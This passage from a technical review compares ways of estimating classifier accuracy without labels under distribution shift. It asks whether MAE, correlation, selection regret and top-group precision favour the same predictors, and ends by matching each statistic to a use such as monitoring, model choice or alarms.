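On ten image and text test sets, the main version of ALSA had errors between 0.5 and 7.8 points. Each of the five competing methods exceeded 11 points on at least one set. ATC was off by 41.6 points on the office photographs of Office-31, where ALSA was off by 7.8. But ATC did better on ImageNet-V2, where its error was 0.8 points and ALSA's was 3.2.

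Li and colleagues also treat classes separately. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the model's confidence with a different parameter for each predicted class, because a model trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages the results of three estimators. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, including skin photographs from seven outside sources.

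| Estimated measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUROC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| F1 score | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| Sensitivity (share of a class that the model finds) | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision (share of predictions of a class that are right) | 27.32 | 24.10 |

MOVAL improves every estimate, but only the one for accuracy is close to precise. Li and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with a clinic's acceptance criteria before deployment. Suppose a clinic requires 85% accuracy and MOVAL estimates 88%. If MOVAL's errors are normally distributed around zero with the MAE above, the true accuracy is below 85% in about 22% of such cases. For an F1 score with the same estimate and requirement, the figure is 44%, so the estimate hardly helps the clinic decide.

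The average also doesn't show how large the error is in difficult cases. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes of a ten-class task, class-specific adjustment reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still large. Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimates on a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

MAE ignores the direction of an error, although an overestimate is usually more dangerous than an underestimate. Unadjusted confidence overestimated performance on every measure in this study. Papers should therefore also report the average signed error, which would be +14 points in the hospital example.

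### Do MAE and correlation favour the same predictors?

The main results for FRAP and MOVAL include estimation errors but not correlations. Liu and colleagues report both errors and correlations for one task, in which neural networks classify research papers linked by citations and the test papers come from different years. Pearson's $r$ measures how well the estimates follow true accuracy across the years. The table shows two of the four network types, SAGE and GIN, and the average over all four.

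| Predictor | SAGE: $r$ | SAGE: MAE | GIN: $r$ | GIN: MAE | Average $r$ | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.85 | 30.09 | 0.91 | 9.06 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 0.98 | 1.72 | 0.85 | 5.86 | 0.91 | 3.67 |
| Importance reweighting | 0.98 | 2.07 | 0.76 | 7.17 | 0.89 | 4.43 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 0.96 | 5.85 | 0.83 | 30.79 | 0.88 | 12.09 |
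| ALSA | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 2.14 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| ATC | 0.98 | 25.31 | 0.82 | 32.28 | 0.83 | 25.31 |
| GNNEvaluator | −0.29 | 10.42 | −0.16 | 9.54 | −0.23 | 10.97 |

Correlation and error rank the predictors differently. Average confidence and DoC have the highest average correlation, while ALSA is fifth by correlation but has by far the lowest error. ATC and ALSA have the same correlation for SAGE, but ATC's error is more than 20 times as large.

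ATC's estimates for SAGE could be useful to someone who has labels from some of the years. The paper also reports an $R^2$ of −48.3 for these estimates, measured against a line on which estimate and accuracy are equal. Together with the MAE, this implies that SAGE's true accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 4 points between years. Since $r$ is 0.98, a line fitted to the labelled years would reduce ATC's typical error from 25 points to below 1 point.

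A predictor can also have a low MAE without tracking accuracy, if the true accuracies are similar. ALSA has the lowest MAE for GIN, at 2.14 points, but its $R^2$ is −0.32. Using GIN's average accuracy as the estimate for every year would have produced a smaller squared error, although a constant estimate could not detect a change. GNNEvaluator, which learns from simulated graphs, has a lower average MAE than ATC even though its estimates tend to fall when accuracy rises.

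The experiment by Peng and colleagues with the constant $T$ in their energy formula showed the same disagreement between correlation and MAE, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### The cost of choosing the wrong model

For someone choosing between models, a bias shared by all of them is harmless. What matters is the accuracy of the chosen model. Selection regret is the accuracy of the best model in the pool minus that of the model with the highest score:

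$$\text{regret}=\max_i a_i-a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i s_i$$

A small example shows how regret and correlation can disagree.

| Model | True accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by score X | Rank by score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 79% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 78% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 77% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 76% | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Score X has a $\rho$ of 0.94 and score Y only 0.49. But choosing by X gives model B, with a regret of 8 points, and choosing by Y gives model A, with a regret of zero. Picking a model at random would give an average regret of 8.3 points, so X is hardly better than chance for choosing a model. The weighted Kendall's $\tau$, which penalises mistakes near the top more heavily, is also higher for X, at 0.76 compared with 0.48. Like $\rho$, it uses only ranks, so it doesn't reflect that A is much better than the other five models,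 which are nearly equal.

X is more useful if the user can label a few images. Its two highest-ranked models include A, so comparing those two on a small labelled set would probably identify the best model. A suitable statistic here is precision among the top-ranked models, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring models that are also among the $k$ most accurate.

Yu and colleagues propose this measure as a supplement to $\rho$, along with the $\rho$ within the group that the score ranks highest. They take the top 10% of the pool, or the top ten models if the pool has fewer than 100. They give two examples from ODP-Bench:

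| | MaNo on ImageNet-A | ATC on one split of NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the pool | 109 | 30 |
| Models in the top group | 11 | 10 |
| $\rho$ over the whole pool | 0.417 | 0.952 |
| Precision in the top group | 0.818 | 0.800 |
| Precision expected by chance | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| $\rho$ within the top group | 0.927 | 0.455 |

Both of MaNo's published correlations (0.417 here and 0.209 in the main table) are below the benchmark's threshold of 0.7. But nine of the 11 models it ranks highest are among the 11 most accurate, and it orders those 11 well. A user has little reason to care how a score orders the many networks that do badly.

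The two precisions are nearly equal, but MaNo's is much further above chance. Ten models are a third of the NICO++ pool, so a random choice would already get a third of them right.

ATC's low $\rho$ within the top group is uncertain, because with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.84. Even if $\rho$ is low, choosing a model by its ATC score may lose little accuracy compared with choosing the best of the ten. The loss is at most one point if the models' accuracies are within a point of each other, but it could be large if they differ by ten points. Selection regret measures this loss, and other researchers could compute it for every test set because the benchmark's models are public.

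Regret depends on a single choice, so it can change completely if one model joins or leaves the pool. Averaging it over many smaller pools makes it more stable. Rozza and colleagues similarly compared their voting methods on all 246 groups of three, five or seven models from their pool of nine. These groups overlap, so they do not replace testing on new models, but they show whether a result depends on one or two models. A study of regret should also include the regret of choosing by in-distribution accuracy.

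### Matching the statistic to the use

Unlike monitoring, an alarm needs a fixed limit. A monitoring score only has to fall when accuracy falls, so a constant bias does no harm, but the same bias can make an alarm based on estimated accuracy fail, as it did at hospitals 3 and 4. The relevant statistics for an alarm are the share of real failures it misses and the share of acceptable test sets on which it goes off. Developers can remove the effect of a constant bias by setting the limit on the score itself, using labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable performance.

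| Use | Suitable statistic | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring one model | $\rho$ between score and accuracy | For that model, across many test sets, with a separate value for each corruption severity |
| Choosing a model | Selection regret, or precision among the top-ranked models if the user can test a shortlist | Across the candidate models on one test set, repeated for other test sets and compared with choosing by in-distribution accuracy |
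| Raising an alarm | Share of failures missed and share of false alarms | At a limit fixed in advance, on labelled test sets both above and below it |
| Reporting an accuracy | MAE and average signed error | On natural shifts not used to fit the line or threshold |
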